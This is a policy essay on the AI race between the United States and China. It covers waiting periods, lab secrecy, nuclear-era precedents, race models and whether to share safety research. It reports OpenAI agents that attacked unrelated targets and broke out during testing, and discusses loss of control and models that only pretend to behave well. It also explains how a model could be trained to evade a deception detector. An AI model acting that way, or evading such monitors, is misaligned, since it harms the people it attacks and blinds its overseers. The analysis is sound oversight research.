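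Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best AI model they have already deployed, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The result depends on one forecasting model of a process that nobody has observed, but it suggests that a 60-day wait would provide about four months of Amodei's "extra year or two". It also suggests that if American laboratories adopted the 60-day wait and Chinese ones did not slow at all, the United States would lose roughly four months of a seven-month lead.

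David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objects that the plan is "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies that asked for them. He argues that a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that these costs are too high for the many small custom models now spreading through businesses. In September he had already called the mood "a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, and had described it as a political ploy by the major companies (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

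The point about fixed costs seems right for audits and risk assessments if the law covers everyone. It applies much less to the waiting period, which would bind only companies that build successive frontier models. A law could exempt small developers from the other requirements, but it would then not cover open models that users have stripped of their safeguards, a long-standing worry among safety advocates.

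Opponents of regulation are not the only ones who suspect Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slower pace could protect Anthropic's position, which Karpf sees as a reason to doubt that the industry should regulate itself. Whatever Amodei's motives, this objection applies less to a rule that a public authority sets and enforces than to an agreement among the leading companies.

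### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Katzke and Futerman, argue against racing on purely selfish grounds. They define racing as making AI decisions mainly to reach AGI first. They begin by granting what advocates of racing usually believe: AGI is possible soon, whoever controls it alone could dominate everyone else, losing the race would be a disaster for national security, and rivals are racing or will.

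Even then, they count five ways in which a race could end in catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Three are the dangers of the Manhattan Trap: war, loss of control, and domination by whoever controls the system. The other two are more gradual. Repeated disruptions could wear down societies until they collapse, or competition could push people to hand decisions to AI one at a time until they had no control left, even though each system did as its users asked. Because these dangers rest on different assumptions, someone who dismisses one still has to deal with the others. Small risks also add up, so if a race created an independent 3 percent chance of each (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be about 14 percent.

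They then question the assumptions they had granted. The first country to build AGI might not be able to dominate the others, so building it first may be less valuable than it seems. Racing might be justified if a rival were certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and think a country can influence its rival's choice through cooperation and perhaps deterrence.

That last step is weaker than the rest, because a state can prefer racing without being certain that its rival will race. In the riskier version of the invented game above, a selfish state does better by racing once the chance that its rival will race exceeds 19 percent. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubted that a race to AGI was under way. That doubt is harder to maintain after the events of 2026, at least for the American laboratories, though Kyle Chan's testimony suggests that the Chinese government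 may still have other aims.

The paper fairly presents another reply from advocates of speed. To learn how to align powerful models, researchers may need to study them and use them as assistants. If so, slowing AI development also slows safety research, and the extra months are worth little. Amodei accepts that this was true in the past. He compares a pause in 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because the models of that time could not act coherently or deceive anyone in a significant way. He thinks developers have learned a great deal from today's models and can still learn much more. The reply is therefore weaker than it was, although lessons from current models may not carry over to much stronger ones.

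In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", his name for the related belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He thinks this belief fails even when judged only by national security. Leads do not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. Good rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. Without safeguards, a country exposes itself to machine-made propaganda and cyberattacks in the near term, then to biological weapons that are easier to make, and eventually to AI it cannot control.

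If a lead lasts only a few months, a country gains little by abandoning safety to get it, but a country that is ahead also has little time for caution. Test scores may exaggerate how quickly leads disappear, because a small gap in scores can correspond to many months of work.

Abiri's claim that rules need not slow innovation depends largely on research about environmental regulation. One review he cites found that such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. This research is a reasonable guide to the effects of security standards, incident reports and tests for dangerous abilities, but it is little help in judging a waiting period, which is meant to slow developers down. A government should therefore be able to require many precautions without losing much of its lead, so this part of the supposed conflict between national security and the safety of humanity is probably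 exaggerated. The choice is difficult when a measure, such as a waiting period, works only by taking time.

### Speed in military use

A country can move quickly to use AI in its military however fast or slowly it develops new models. Anthropic argues that a government could deploy a new capability for targeting, hacking or controlling drone swarms within weeks. It reports that China's military already buys commercial systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate groups of uncrewed vehicles. If a Chinese laboratory had built the equivalent of Mythos Preview first, Beijing would have had the first chance to use it to break into American infrastructure.

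Early adoption also helps defenders. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But such advantages can be brief. The Chinese company Zhipu took only about five months to catch up in building cyberattack tools.

The OpenAI incident illustrates the danger of deploying systems too early. Amodei describes agents that attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small in a company's test, but a military agent that did the same during a crisis might break into a nuclear rival's command network, and the rival would have no good way to know that nobody had ordered the attack.

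Armed forces have selfish reasons to avoid unreliable weapons, which can kill their own soldiers or fail in battle. To that extent, national security already favours careful testing. National security and the safety of humanity conflict when commanders fear that the slower side will lose. If one side lets machines respond within seconds, the other is under pressure to do the same, and people on both sides have little time to notice a mistake. As in the race to build AI, countries outside the conflict would share the danger.

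In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk". According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, while nearly a thousand of their employees urged the companies to resist pressure to loosen their limits.

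A government can fairly object that a private supplier should not decide how an elected government defends the country. But the supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails, and punishing it for refusing a use discourages other suppliers from speaking up. The dispute also shows that companies face the same problem as countries, because if a competitor takes the contract, one company's refusal may only change who supplies the weapon.

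Anthropic was refusing only some military work. By June it had reportedly placed engineers with the National Security Agency to carry out offensive cyber operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

Governments have agreed most easily on limiting AI's role in nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Neither country gave up much, because no leader gains by letting a machine start a nuclear war, and each is safer if the other's leader keeps the decision too. However, the statement included no way to check compliance, and it did not rule out AI in the systems that detect attacks and advise leaders, so a president could still make the final decision based on a machine's false warning.

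In Shenzhen in November 2026, the two countries reportedly agreed on human involvement in military decisions. This would be more demanding if applied to conventional weapons, because requiring a person to approve each strike can take away some of the speed a force wanted from AI. But "involvement" can mean very little. It covers an officer who has an hour and independent intelligence for each target and is likely to catch the system's errors, but also one who approves a long list of targets at a few seconds each and is unlikely to catch them.

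## Does secrecy around AI laboratories make the world safer?

A country that wants to keep its lead in AI has reason to tell its rivals as little as possible, but the effects of secrecy depend on what a laboratory hides. Hiding its methods, meaning the training techniques and design choices that make its models good, mainly slows rivals down. Hiding how capable its newest models are can ease a race or intensify it. A laboratory can also hide how it decides that a model is safe, including its test results, its internal disagreements and the risks it chose to accept. This does little for a country's security and shuts out most of the people who might notice a mistake.

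### Methods as defence secrets

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that American laboratories should guard the techniques behind AGI as closely as the blueprints of a B-21 bomber, but were guarding them about as well as an ordinary start-up would. He based this partly on an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three every year. US chip controls raise Chinese laboratories' computing costs by perhaps the same factor, so a year of leaked methods could cancel out the effect of the controls. He thought that by the time AGI arrived, the accumulated secrets could be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing.

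Aschenbrenner also thought laboratories could keep these secrets. Probably only a few dozen people at a laboratory need to know how a breakthrough works in detail, and some trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. Strict security might slow research by 10 percent, which no company wants to accept alone. But he argued that the United States would do better to keep 90 percent of its progress to itself than to share all of it with China.

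If he is right, the leading country gains, and so does everyone else if it uses its lead to work on safety. Terrorists would also find it harder to build dangerous systems. Rival laboratories lose, as do university researchers and smaller countries, who cannot check unpublished techniques.

His forecast is hard to judge two years later. He warned in 2024 that the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, and expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they could prevent this. China has been about seven months behind on average. Leaks could explain that, but so could independent discovery or distillation, which requires only a finished model's outputs. At his estimated rate of progress, seven months of improvement in methods has only about the same effect as doubling computing power.

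Aschenbrenner's precedent comes from nuclear physics. After the discovery of fission, Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and others wanted physicists to continue their research but stop publishing it, because they feared the Nazis would build a bomb first. Niels Bohr objected that secrecy must never enter physics. He also doubted that anyone would manage to produce nuclear energy. Szilard kept pressing, and Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld a 1940 measurement showing that graphite was suitable for sustaining a chain reaction. The German physicist Walther Bothe then got the same measurement wrong, and the German project turned to heavy water instead.

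Aschenbrenner believes this mistaken measurement of graphite doomed the German bomb. That is a lot to attribute to one measurement, since the Germans might have found the error themselves and would have needed far more than graphite to build a weapon. Still, Bohr was wrong about nuclear energy, and Szilard's caution did little harm if the Germans were never close to a bomb.

### What the atomic spies changed

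Secrecy was much less effective against the Soviet Union. As AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes, the managers of Los Alamos separated working groups, housed scientists and their families in government homes and monitored their contact with the outside world. Soviet spies made up fewer than one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's employees, but they still passed on about 10,000 pages of its technical material. Two of them independently supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which Soviet engineers copied for their first test in August 1949.

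The historian David Holloway estimated that without spies the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, so theft saved it two or three years. Michael Gordin, another historian, questions whether theft saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, but he accepts that it spared them much uncertainty. Holloway's estimate seems more plausible, since checking a working design is usually quicker than inventing one. Even a small gain may have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but supported one in 1950, partly because he thought his new bomb would deter the United States.

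A two-year saving from espionage would be more than three times the average American lead in AI. However, spies cannot steal data centres, and an experienced researcher's sense of what to try next is hard to write down. Stolen methods are also worth less if progress comes mainly from more computing power.

Theft can make the race more or less dangerous. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races for risky technologies, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile does not use the technology unless it catches up. Theft could therefore lead it to use the technology sooner. Between bitter enemies, a wide gap can be more dangerous than a narrow one, because the laggard may see cutting corners on safety as its only chance. Theft might then lower the risk by narrowing the gap, but discovering spies makes states more hostile to each other. In 1946 the exposure of Alan Nunn May,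 a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union in Canada, may have reduced the chance of an agreement to put nuclear weapons under international control.

Efforts to catch spies did damage too. The United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, on unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China. In 1954 it revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos. One of the charges against him was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. His objections were mainly moral and strategic, but any colleague who had safety concerns could see that it was dangerous to voice them. Vetting AI researchers could also discourage criticism, because a researcher who criticises a project may look disloyal. And if only the more careful laboratories vet their staff, the people they reject may go to less careful ones.

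### Should rivals know how capable each other's models are?

A government may hide a powerful model to avoid alarming its rival, or hide a weak one to avoid looking vulnerable. In both cases, the rival has to guess how capable the model is.

In the precipice model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the side with the highest capability minus safety wins, the effect of openness depends on what it reveals. Suppose that capability ranges from 0 to 1, that each side considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, and that the leader's capability is 1. If neither side can see the other's capability, the leader's best safety level is 0.5, which leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public and the rival's is 0.2, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8 without falling behind, and the risk drops to 20 percent. If the rival's is 0.9, the leader can maintain only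 0.1, and the risk rises to 90 percent. When the rival's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average risk with openness is also 50 percent, so in this example openness makes some races safer and others more dangerous without changing the average.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the original model. The side with the higher score usually wins, but how often depends on a number, m, which they call decisiveness. A side whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)). When m is 0, each side has an even chance of winning. As m grows, the result approaches that of the original model, in which the side with the higher score always wins.

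Luck matters most when two rivals know that they are exactly level. If one gives up a little safety, its chance of winning rises by m/4 times that amount. As in the original model, with enmity at its maximum, each unit of added chance is worth s, the safety level, and the cost is half the safety given up. Setting ms/4 equal to 1/2 gives s = 2/m, up to a maximum of 1. The formulas give these results:

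| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a side 0.1 ahead wins | Chance of disaster when rivals know they are level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% |
| 6 | 65% | 67% |
| 20 | 88% | 90% |

When luck is important enough, even a very close race is safe, because cutting corners barely improves the odds. Under secrecy, the danger is instead that a weak side cuts corners without knowing whether the gap is too wide to close. More luck reduces this danger too, but more slowly. In one simulation with high enmity, openness was safer when m, which measures how much a lead matters relative to luck, was below 6, and secrecy was safer above it. When m is 6, a side that is 0.1 ahead wins only 65 percent of the time, so secrecy can become the safer choice well before small leads decide the race.

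In the model, openness is therefore safer in the early stages of a technology, when nobody knows which approach will work, and secrecy is safer late in a race, when the approach is known. It is hard to say which stage AI is in now. Small advantages probably matter a lot if more computing reliably produces better AI systems, and less if the next advance depends on an idea nobody has had yet. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

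Cold War cases illustrate these effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Soviet boasts encouraged the belief. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Secrecy about a large gap had fuelled a race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 intensified competition by revealing a close rival, which pushed Washington to speed up its own satellite. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and provoked no race. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they do not test it. In another example of the effects of ignorance, Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to help build the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

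An experiment with 338 people raises some doubt that openness would calm a country that is behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired players who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and brought a larger immediate reward, but raised that player's own risk of a setback. Players who had fallen behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The clearer result was that they were more likely to choose it after their opponent had. The researchers' preregistered predictions about risk levels and attitudes to risk failed. The experiment is weak evidence about states, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an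 AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

Hidden capability is a bigger problem when rivals are trying to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that joint restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide progress until they deploy it, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from April 2025, the AI Futures Project guessed that companies typically announced a new frontier capability three to nine months after first achieving it. An advance could therefore stay hidden for a period as long as the whole American lead.

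Roussel and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that a moratorium is more stable when neither side knows who is ahead. The two ideas are compatible. A state that is unsure whether it is ahead may be more willing to stop, but once it has, it needs to know that its rival has stopped too.

### What a classified project would lose

Hiding how a laboratory decides what is safe protects the people who made the decision from being embarrassed or overruled, and it harms everyone who would suffer if they were wrong. The country benefits much less than the decision-makers do, because an argument that a model is safe seldom helps a rival build a better one. A few details do need protection, such as how a company detects misuse or what a test revealed about making a pathogen.

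Governments rarely classify only the details that need it. The AI Futures Project expects that in a secret AGI project, a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the newest models could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. They might have to judge, for example, whether a well-behaved system was only pretending, or whether to accept a delay and a weaker model so that people could monitor its reasoning. Officials would bring in few outside experts because each one could leak information.

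During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The project's own scientists did the calculations and concluded that this was very unlikely. They were right, but they could rely on well-understood physics. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what aims a large AI model will acquire in training.

Secrecy also makes whistleblowing harder. Aschenbrenner counts the power to threaten leakers with prison among the advantages of a government project. But the threat would apply to a worried engineer as well as a spy. The AI Futures Project argues that a president who had already approved the project would be inclined to treat anyone who exposed its dangers as a traitor.

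Legislators might know as little as the public. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, worried that Congress would learn how much it cost and cut off the money. Stalin ended up knowing more about the bomb than Congress did. The few people in control of an AGI project could also use the system against their fellow citizens, a danger that Katzke and Futerman describe. Secrecy meant to be temporary may also last longer than planned. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, warns that such controls do not go away quickly once in place.

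The AI Futures Project would keep the model weights secret but open up most of the rest. Companies would publish what their best internal models can do and why they consider them safe, let employees criticise that reasoning in public, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to checking the safety arguments and studying the models. It expects the loss of security to be small, since Chinese intelligence would probably learn most of this anyway.

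That last assumption is less convincing for access to the model than for published results. China may well find out that a powerful model exists, but 10,000 accounts would give it many more chances to copy the model through distillation. A laboratory could publish test results and safety arguments while giving far fewer people access to the model, which would keep much of the benefit at lower risk.

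Defenders of classification can reply that reviewers with security clearances could do the same job, and in one respect do it better, because a company can show them methods and internal records it would never publish. They could also examine a model long before its release, which matters because the OpenAI agents that broke out in July did so during the company's own testing.

Governments already have some of the necessary skills, as CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 show. But both were Chinese models, and measuring what a rival's model can do is easier than telling one's own government that its most valuable project should stop. Checking a model for hidden aims also requires different methods from measuring its capabilities. The White House accord and Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators are both voluntary, and no new law requires such access.

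Clearance also gives the government power over the reviewer, because an official who dislikes a finding can end the reviewer's access. Other experts cannot check work they are not allowed to read. Cleared review would be a much better substitute for public scrutiny if reviewers answered to a body outside the project, could take their concerns directly to Congress, and could delay a model until someone responded.

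## Should a country share its safety research with a rival?

In the early 1960s, the United States helped its main enemy, the Soviet Union, make nuclear weapons safer by sharing basic designs for permissive action links (PALs). A PAL is a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. American officials wanted locks on Soviet weapons as well as their own, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have started a war that neither government wanted. The designs gave Moscow little military advantage, since a lock does not make a bomb more powerful or a missile more accurate.

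Governments face a similar choice over AI safety research. A country that learns how to keep its models under control could teach its rival to do the same, and so prevent an accident that would harm both. But few AI safety methods are as separate from the rest of the system as a lock is.

### Which rivals got the locks

The United States has not helped every rival in this way. To find out why, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding used archives and interviews to compare four cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). American officials shared simple locks with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963, and more complex safety devices with Russia between 1994 and 2007. They withheld complex devices from China between 1990 and 1999 and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003.

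Ding found that whether the United States shared a device depended heavily on how complex it was. Americans could explain an early lock in general terms without revealing how the weapon around it worked. Later, more complex devices were harder to copy from a description and harder to discuss without revealing parts of the warhead's design. To use them, another country's engineers needed practical help from people they knew and had some reason to trust. The United States shared complex devices only where its weapons scientists already worked with the other country's.

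This explanation is plausible, but four cases are too few to separate the effect of scientists' relationships from that of politics. Russia in the 1990s was friendlier than the Soviet Union had been, and American officials feared that Russian weapons might be stolen. Those circumstances encouraged scientists to work together and also gave officials a reason to share.

Officials raised two objections to sharing. One was that a safer rival may take more risks. A government that trusts its locks might send more weapons to the front or keep more of them on high alert. Suppose a lock cuts each weapon's chance of unauthorised use by nine-tenths (an invented figure). The rival would have to expose more than ten times as many weapons to that risk before sharing the lock increased the total danger. That seems unlikely for locks, but a weaker safeguard is easier to offset. If an AI safety method halves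 the danger of each system, the total danger rises once the rival deploys more than twice as many. In the coordination game described earlier, halving every risk led both states to race and tripled the final danger.

The other objection was that sharing may reveal a country's own weak points. Someone who knows how a lock works can more easily work out how to pick it, or how to jam it so that the owner cannot fire the weapon. The United States could limit this danger by explaining the principle and keeping the details of its own locks secret, though this was easier for the simple devices of the 1960s than for later ones.

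### The nuclear exchanges with China

Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, helped build the relationship with China that was missing, according to Ding's theory. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Chinese scientists asked for help with PALs in the early 1980s, when Harold Agnew, an earlier Los Alamos director, visited their nuclear test site. US energy officials refused because they said the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty forbade it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

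By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues had concluded that China relied more on careful handling than on design to prevent accidents with its warheads. Its weapons apparently lacked a standard protection that prevents a nuclear explosion if the explosive around the core is accidentally set off at one point. The Americans also thought that Russia might have helped China with PALs. If so, the earlier refusal to share PALs had not kept them from China, and the United States had lost a chance to influence how China used them.

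The two countries' laboratories began a formal exchange programme that year. Hecker wanted it to include weapons safety, but the State Department limited it to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and guarding nuclear material. In June 1998 the scientists spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting such material. China was improving its weapons at the same time. While Hecker was visiting its main weapons laboratory in October 1994, the laboratory tested the principles of a more advanced warhead without his knowledge.

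The programme collapsed in 1999 after a committee of the House of Representatives under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. China cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories, and officials in Washington strongly discouraged such contact. A separate panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying, which had probably sped up its work. But the panel thought China had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones, and it urged the government to consider the safety value of contact between the laboratories.

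The exchange programme's workshops cannot have been the source of the leak, because they began in 1996 and a Chinese informant had revealed the leak in 1995. Earlier visits are harder to rule out, because Chinese scientists had been coming to Los Alamos since 1978. Hecker says nobody has ever proved the accusations of spying at the laboratory, but he helped set up the exchanges and has an interest in defending them.

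When the Bush administration tried to revive the programme, a Chinese general asked for a letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials were willing to say it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial. Work with China's civilian institutes did resume. It improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics and led to a training centre that opened in 2016. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, now reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement in that work too. Russia's weapons institutes kept working with China's until at least 2020, mostly on science relevant to weapons. The United States lost one of its few views into China's nuclear programme, which continued to advance.

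A spying scandal elsewhere could end an AI exchange in the same way, even if the exchange had leaked nothing. A government that had not kept a record of the benefits would find the exchange hard to defend.

### When safety research makes a model better

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also cites the precedent of the locks and suggests that the United States may again protect itself by making its rivals safer. But it warns that help with safety could also advance China's AI capabilities, so it says it is safer to avoid technical matters and discuss subjects such as risk management procedures.

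Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, shows why the warning is needed. People compare pairs of answers from a model and say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores each answer. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a two-point lead for the first gives 88 percent. Developers then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for changing it too much.

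Training a model with human feedback is safety research because people can reward the model for refusing to help with a weapon or for admitting that it does not know something. It is also capability research because they reward the model for following complicated instructions and giving useful answers. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size that had not been. The method works for whatever goal the trainer chooses, so a military laboratory could use it to reward successful cyberattacks.

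A country could still gain by sharing such a method. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Sheehan thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it.

The invented game from earlier can test this kind of trade. Suppose both states are going fast, each causes half of the 16 percent chance of catastrophe, and one of them finds a technique that removes a quarter of the risk from any system that uses it. If it keeps the technique to itself, the total risk falls to 14 percent, and the state expects 0.86 × 70 = 60.2 points. If it shares the technique, the risk falls to 12 percent, but suppose the rival's models also improve and the state's chance of winning drops from 50 percent to 48. The state then expects 0.88 × (0.48 × 100 + 0.52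 × 40) = 60.5 points, slightly more than if it had kept the technique to itself.

The result depends heavily on how much of its lead the state loses by sharing. If sharing lowered its chance of winning by more than about 2.7 percentage points, a selfish state would keep the technique secret, even though sharing would make the world two percentage points safer. Nobody can measure either quantity this precisely, and there is no simple way to convert a 2 percent gain in a model's capability into a change in the chance of winning. But even a state that cares only about itself should benefit from sharing a method that improves safety a lot and capability only a little.

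### Four risks of working together

In the most systematic treatment of the question, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four ways in which joint research could backfire:

- It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, because a safety method also improves performance or makes a system easier to deploy.
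- It could help the rival more than the country that shares, and so shrink its lead.
- It could expose other secrets. A joint study of how AI might attack a power grid, for example, could require each side to describe its own grid's defences.
- It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

They then rate four areas of research against these risks.

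| Area of research | Advances capability everywhere | Advances the rival's capability | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

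Verification research is well suited to sharing because it aims to confirm a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used, without improving the model. The main worry is that one side could plant a flaw in the tools that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They score best because they mostly record what both sides already know. But governments and companies often use international standards to favour their own industries.

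Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety research. A computing cluster that can run large safety experiments can also train a dangerous model, though sharing the cluster would give each side a better chance of noticing this. Sharing software for safety tests carries less risk.

Evaluations measure what a model can do or how safely it behaves. To find out whether a model could help build a weapon, testers have to get the best performance out of it, and the techniques they use may also be useful to developers. Simply telling early language models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks. A test for weapons skills can also contain sensitive knowledge, and it gives anyone who wants a model with those skills a way to measure progress.

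These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and they cover only the risks of cooperation. Protocols may be safe to share largely because they contain little that is new. Sheehan thinks some of the most valuable things the two countries could exchange are tests for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations as riskier than protocols, so the safest topic may not be the most useful one. Sheehan suggests discussing general approaches instead if the technical details prove too risky. That would protect secrets, but engineers might learn much less.

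The table also leaves out training methods that change how a model behaves, such as learning from human feedback. These are among the hardest to separate from capability. The framework is more useful for these methods as a list of questions than as a set of scores.

### A technique for detecting deception

Suppose American researchers find a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its users. They might record the numbers inside the model while it gives answers already known to be honest or deceptive, then train a small program to distinguish the two. The program could check the same numbers while the model is in use and warn a human supervisor when they resemble those recorded during deceptive answers.

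The detector would not make a model better at mathematics or hacking, so its direct effect on capability would be small. But it could speed up development, because companies could give more work to models they had reason to trust. It could also help a rival's armed forces, which might otherwise hesitate to deploy an AI agent that could mislead its commanders. Because control over a powerful system is itself a military advantage, *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that uses much the same example, goes too far when it argues that publication "costs nothing strategically" because such methods only help against loss of control. The strategic harm from publication may still be small compared with the harm from an accident.

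The risk of exposing secrets depends on what the researchers release. The program and its results on an open-weight model would reveal little about American frontier models. The examples used to train the program could reveal much more, especially if they came from classified tests. A list of the lies it missed would show an attacker where American defences were weak.

The biggest danger is that a developer with a copy of the detector could train a model until the detector stopped flagging it, without making the model any more honest. The developer could do this deliberately, to pass an inspection, or by accident, if it rewarded the model for answers that the detector did not flag. The country could reduce this danger by publishing one detector and keeping others secret to check the results.

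Publishing the detector would help developers in every country and let outside experts look for mistakes. Giving it only to the rival would make evasion by third parties less likely, but leave everyone else unprotected. The rival might also suspect that a secret gift was a trap, and engineers from both countries would probably need to work together to adapt the detector to different models. Ding's cases suggest that such work is hard to arrange between scientists who have not cooperated before. Classifying the detector would best protect the country's own defences, but would not reduce the danger from the rival's models.

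An example with invented numbers shows when each choice is best for the world. Suppose the country's own models carry a 4 percent risk of catastrophe, the rival's another 4 percent and everyone else's 2 percent, for a total of about 10 percent. The detector halves the risk from any model it monitors, as long as nobody learns to evade it.

| Choice | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Classify it | 8% |
| Give it privately to the rival | 6% |
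| Publish it, if it still works as well | 5% |
| Publish it, if evasion halves its effect | 7.5% |

Publishing the detector is better than sharing it privately with the rival if it still removes more than 40 percent of the risk once published, and better than classifying it if it still removes more than 20 percent. Even a country that cared equally about everyone could therefore have a good reason not to publish a detector that works poorly once its targets know about it. The case for publishing is much stronger if the detector keeps working.

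Some methods will combine a safety technique with details that mainly improve performance. The LessWrong essay suggests removing those details before publication, even if that makes the work harder to reproduce. This seems sensible, but a security agency will tend to remove too many details. The essay would let an independent technical authority decide what to remove.

### What the two countries share now

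Researchers share far more than governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than scientists from any other two countries. In AI safety, China was American researchers' most common foreign partner from 2017 to 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American safety papers, however, have no foreign co-author. Researchers also share by publishing. The British government's AI institute, for example, has released its Inspect testing software for anyone to use.

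American and Chinese official institutions have grown further apart. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes how the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in 2025, dropping "safety" from its name, and how the international network of such institutes dropped the word too. China was never a member of that network. Chinese researchers founded their own safety research network the same year. American and Chinese researchers still meet. In March 2026, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum compared the two countries' rules for frontier AI with scholars at Fudan University.

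Longer-running talks have produced modest results. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has held 14 rounds of discussions with the Brookings Institution since 2019, and the two have published three reports on AI terminology. Shared definitions are useful if officials have to talk during a crisis, but they will not make a model safer.

The most powerful AI tools are still not shared with rivals. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave about 150 organisations in 15 countries access to Mythos Preview so that they could strengthen their software. None was Chinese, and Amodei turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. The refusal is understandable, because a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. A safety lesson learned from using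 Mythos would be much easier to share than the model itself.

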